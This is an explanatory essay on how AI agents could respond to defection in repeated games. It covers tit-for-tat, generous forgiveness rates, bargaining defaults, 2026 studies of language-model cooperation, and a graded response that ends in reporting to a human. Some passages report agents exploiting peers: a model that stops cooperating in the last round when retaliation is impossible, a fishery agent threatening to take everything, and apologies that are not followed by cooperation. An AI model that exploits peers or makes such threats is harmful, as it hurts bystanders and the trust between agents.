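The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard model for choosing a response to defection. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. But these players meet again, so a player that defects now may score less in later rounds.

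Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, but it handles mistakes badly. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) explains that after one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating forever. The table follows two players, A and B, after A defects by mistake in round 2. It also shows permanent punishment (grim trigger), in which a player never cooperates again after one defection.

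| Round | Tit-for-tat | Points (A, B) | Permanent punishment | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate | 3, 3 | Both cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 2 | A defects by mistake | 5, 0 | A defects by mistake | 5, 0 |
| 3 | B retaliates | 0, 5 | B retaliates | 0, 5 |
| 4 | A retaliates | 5, 0 | Both defect | 1, 1 |
| 5 | B retaliates | 0, 5 | Both defect | 1, 1 |

Over the ten rounds that start with the mistake, each player gets 25 points with tit-for-tat and 13 with permanent punishment, compared with 30 without the mistake.

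Further mistakes can move two tit-for-tat players back to cooperation or into mutual defection. If mistakes are rare, the players spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting together. Their average is 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 points, 25% less than the 3 points they would get from full cooperation. The mathematician Karl Sigmund gives the same loss in Discover's *Forgiveness Math* and points out that choosing at random would score just as well.

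Software agents often take turns acting, which makes tit-for-tat worse. Neill shows that a single error then leads directly to continuous mutual defection. Permanent punishment is also hard to abandon once it is common. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) shows that in a population of permanent punishers, no player gains by switching strategy alone, even though mistakes leave them all badly off.

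A software agent can also defect because of a formatting error. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the program records a defection if an agent's answer is still unreadable after one retry. This fallback is a design choice, and a tit-for-tat peer would respond by defecting in the next round. Recording "no valid answer" instead would let the peer ask again.

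In a group, punishment also hurts agents that did nothing wrong. In one of Kulshreshtha and colleagues' plans, an agent takes 40 units every round, forever, once anyone takes more than 8. The plan gives the example of an agent that takes 15. If the other three take 8 each, the total catch is 39 and the pool recovers. But if the punisher then takes 40 a round while the other three take 8 each, the fishery collapses in the third round.

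### Why forgive one time in three

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and sometimes cooperates after a defection. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in simulations that this strategy can take over a population. With these payoffs, its forgiveness rate is one in three, the highest rate at which a player can forgive before others gain by defecting. Per Molander had found the same rate earlier.

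Suppose the player forgives a defection with probability g. A peer that defects once gains 5 − 3 = 2 points in that round. If it cooperates in the next round, the player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the peer gets 0 instead of 3, an expected loss of 3(1 − g). The peer gains nothing overall by defecting as long as 2 ≤ 3(1 − g), so g can be at most 1/3.

If the player forgives with probability g, a peer that always defects gets 5 points when the player forgives and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 4g. To keep this at or below the 3 points from cooperation, g can be at most 1/2. The other condition limits g to 1/3, so g can be at most 1/3 to satisfy both. The formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* takes the smaller of these two limits.

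With this rate, two generous players retaliate only twice on average after a mistake before they cooperate again. But one third is the most a player can afford to forgive. At exactly that rate, a peer that defects every other round averages 3 points, the same as an honest one, while the forgiving player averages about 2.2. The rate also works only under several conditions:

- **The players must be likely to meet again.** If the chance of another round is p, the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3p), which is 26% when p is 0.9 and 17% when it is 0.8. At two thirds or below, the player can't afford to forgive at all.
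- **The peer must not know which defections the player will forgive.** Otherwise it could defect on exactly those occasions.
- **Strict players may have to come first.** In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, defectors took over unless about 1% of the initial population played tit-for-tat. The strict players drove the defectors out and then lost ground to the generous ones.
- **Other players' ways of handling mistakes matter.** *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found generosity highly effective against players that hadn't adapted to mistakes. Against those that had, contrition restored cooperation faster. A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts the retaliation without hitting back.

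A fixed rate also ignores what an agent knows about its peer. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, calculate how many defections an agent should blame on error. Over h rounds, the number is

½ × (h + ln(pʰ/(1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)), rounded down

Here p is the chance that the peer's intentions stay cooperative from one round to the next, and ε is the chance that any action comes out wrong. If ε = 0.1, then over five rounds the agent should excuse two defections by a peer with p = 0.95 but only one by a peer with p = 0.5.

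In simulations, this reasoning helped against tit-for-tat at most error rates. But as at the crossing, it could fail when both players used it. Cooperation then collapsed once errors rose from 10% to 15%, because each player took the other's retaliation as evidence of hostility.

### What each side gets if talks fail

Agents that negotiate also need a default for when they can't agree. Economists call what each side gets without a deal its disagreement point. In the mathematician John Nash's bargaining model, if the two sides can divide money freely, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever a deal adds.

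Suppose agents for companies A and B negotiate over how to split the $100 a day they would save by sharing a delivery truck. The illustrative numbers in the table show how B's default changes the deal.

| What happens if talks fail | Payoffs without a deal (A, B) | Shares in a deal (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own truck | $0, $0 | $50, $50 |
| B carries A's goods anyway | $60, $0 | $80, $20 |
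| B blocks A's deliveries, at some cost to itself | −$40, −$10 | $35, $65 |
| Both block each other's deliveries | −$50, −$50 | $50, $50 |
| B shares a truck with another company | $0, $30 | $35, $65 |

If B's default is to give way, A has little reason to offer much. If B's default is to block deliveries, B gets a better deal, but only by threatening harm that would also fall on A's customers, who have no say in the talks. If A adopts the same threat, the deal returns to an even split and a breakdown costs both companies more. Having another partner gets B the same $65 without threatening anyone, so it is the better way to strengthen a default.

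In Kulshreshtha and colleagues' fishery, one agent demanded 25 units a month and warned that it would take everything if anyone objected, a harsh disagreement point. The fishery's score fell from 100 to 20.

Exploitation can also be much less obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a strategy called Extort-2, which earns twice as much above the mutual-defection payoff as its opponent. Against a player that always cooperates, it defects in only a quarter of rounds and averages 3.5 points per round, while the other player averages 2.25. Mutual defection would give the victim only 1 point, so tolerating the exploitation looks reasonable round by round, but doing so gives the extorter no reason to stop.

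### What current models do after a defection

Across the 2026 experiments, many language models responded to how a peer behaved, but the findings on forgiveness varied widely. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played repeated games against an AI, and tit-for-tat described the AI's play most often in every version of the experiment. When the players could talk beforehand, permanent punishment fitted 43% of the AI's play. That figure is uncertain because the two strategies look identical until somebody defects.

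*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models. The table shows how often some of them cooperated, given the other player's last move.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
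| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Most of these models forgave far less than one time in three. Llama did the reverse of tit-for-tat and cooperated more after a defection, which would reward a peer for defecting.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) found much more forgiveness. They told two copies of the same model that one had just defected while the other cooperated. Each copy could apologize, and both then chose their next move. After the defector apologized, the wronged copy cooperated in 76% of cases for Claude Opus 4.8, 66% for GPT-5.5, 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21% for Mistral Large 3.

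Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both studies, with rates of 0.4% and 46%, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. The apology may have helped, but the wronged copy of Claude cooperated 46% of the time even without one. Affonso's figures also combine all opponents, including programs that always defect, and refusing to forgive those programs is correct.

Ufeoshi and colleagues also used different payoffs, with three sets of penalties. By the formula for generous tit-for-tat, a player could safely forgive up to two thirds of defections under the first set, three quarters under the second and none under the third. In two of the three games, a player could therefore safely forgive much more often than with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

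An apology does not reliably predict what an agent will do next. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated at least 96% of the time after apologizing for their own defection, but Mistral did so only 48% of the time. In a second experiment, where agents could also offer compensation, mutual cooperation followed apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not from Claude and Mistral.

A change in behavior may be more convincing. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes two competing producers that earn the most together if each makes 3.75 units. When the researchers had one producer raise its output to 5.625, the other responded with 5. In the next round, the first cut its output to 2.5, and the other went straight back to 3.75. In this single demonstration, the model punished its peer moderately and stopped once the peer cut its output.

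A good record doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep cooperating. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Cooperation also fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, so updating an agent's model can make it much less cooperative.

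### A graded response

An agent that doesn't know why its peer defected can start with a mild response and escalate if the problem continues. One reasonable sequence has five steps:

1. **Check.** After the first defection, the agent keeps cooperating but asks what happened and compares the answer with logs or receipts. The peer's apology isn't enough.
2. **Limit exposure.** After a second defection within ten rounds, it works with the peer only on small tasks, pays on delivery and removes any access the peer doesn't need.
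3. **Withdraw.** After a third, it stops working with the peer and says so, since an unexplained withdrawal can itself look like defection. It first finishes or hands over any work that others depend on.
4. **Report to a human.** The report lists what the peer did, what the agent checked and what it has already changed. The agent stays withdrawn until someone answers, so a slow reply does little damage.
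5. **Readmit.** The peer returns on small, reversible tasks and regains larger ones through good behavior.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two strategies for responding to a peer that defects. Gradual tit-for-tat punishes each new defection for longer than the last, then cooperates twice to restore cooperation. Omega tit-for-tat cooperates to break a cycle of retaliation but stops cooperating with a peer that keeps exploiting it. Omega tit-for-tat finished second in a 2005 tournament similar to Axelrod's, in which plain tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of 50.

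The table tests the thresholds above by giving the chance that a peer triggers each step within ten rounds, assuming mistakes and random defections are independent.

| Peer | Agent limits exposure | Agent withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes 1% of the time | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Makes mistakes 5% of the time | 9% | 1% |
| Makes mistakes 10% of the time | 26% | 7% |
| Defects at random 25% of the time | 76% | 47% |
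| Defects every other round | Certain | Certain, by round 6 |
| Always defects | Certain, in round 2 | Certain, in round 3 |

The sequence loses few points against a peer that always defects. If limiting exposure cuts the stakes to a tenth, the agent scores 2.1 points less than it would by defecting from the start. Generous tit-for-tat loses about a third of a point every round, or roughly 33 points over 100 rounds, because it keeps forgiving defections.

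Honest peers that make mistakes are harder to treat fairly. Over 100 rounds, a peer that makes mistakes 10% of the time has at least an even chance of triggering a withdrawal. Checking the logs should reduce this risk, because the agent needn't count defections that turn out to be faults. The agent may still want to give a peer that fails this often less important work.

The sequence fails against a peer that cooperates until the stakes are high and then defects once, because the money is gone by the time the agent checks. The only protection is to limit in advance how much the agent can lose in any single step, especially the last one.

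Withdrawing also works less well in a shared fishery, because the defector can still take fish. The other agents can cut their catch to keep the fish stock from collapsing while they report the problem to someone who can impose a limit. Yielding is then only temporary, so the defector can't count on 300 units.

An agent must readmit a peer slowly enough to protect itself, but it can't require a past free of defections. As with the vehicle trust scores, old evidence should count for less. *The Memory Curse* (2026) links longer memory of past play to weaker cooperation among language-model agents, which is a reason to judge a returning peer mainly on recent rounds. The human who handles the report can keep the full record, in case the same peer keeps returning and defecting. Reid and colleagues recommend testing new multi-agent systems in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. The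 same approach suits a returning peer, and also a trusted peer whose model has just changed, because its good record belongs to the old version.
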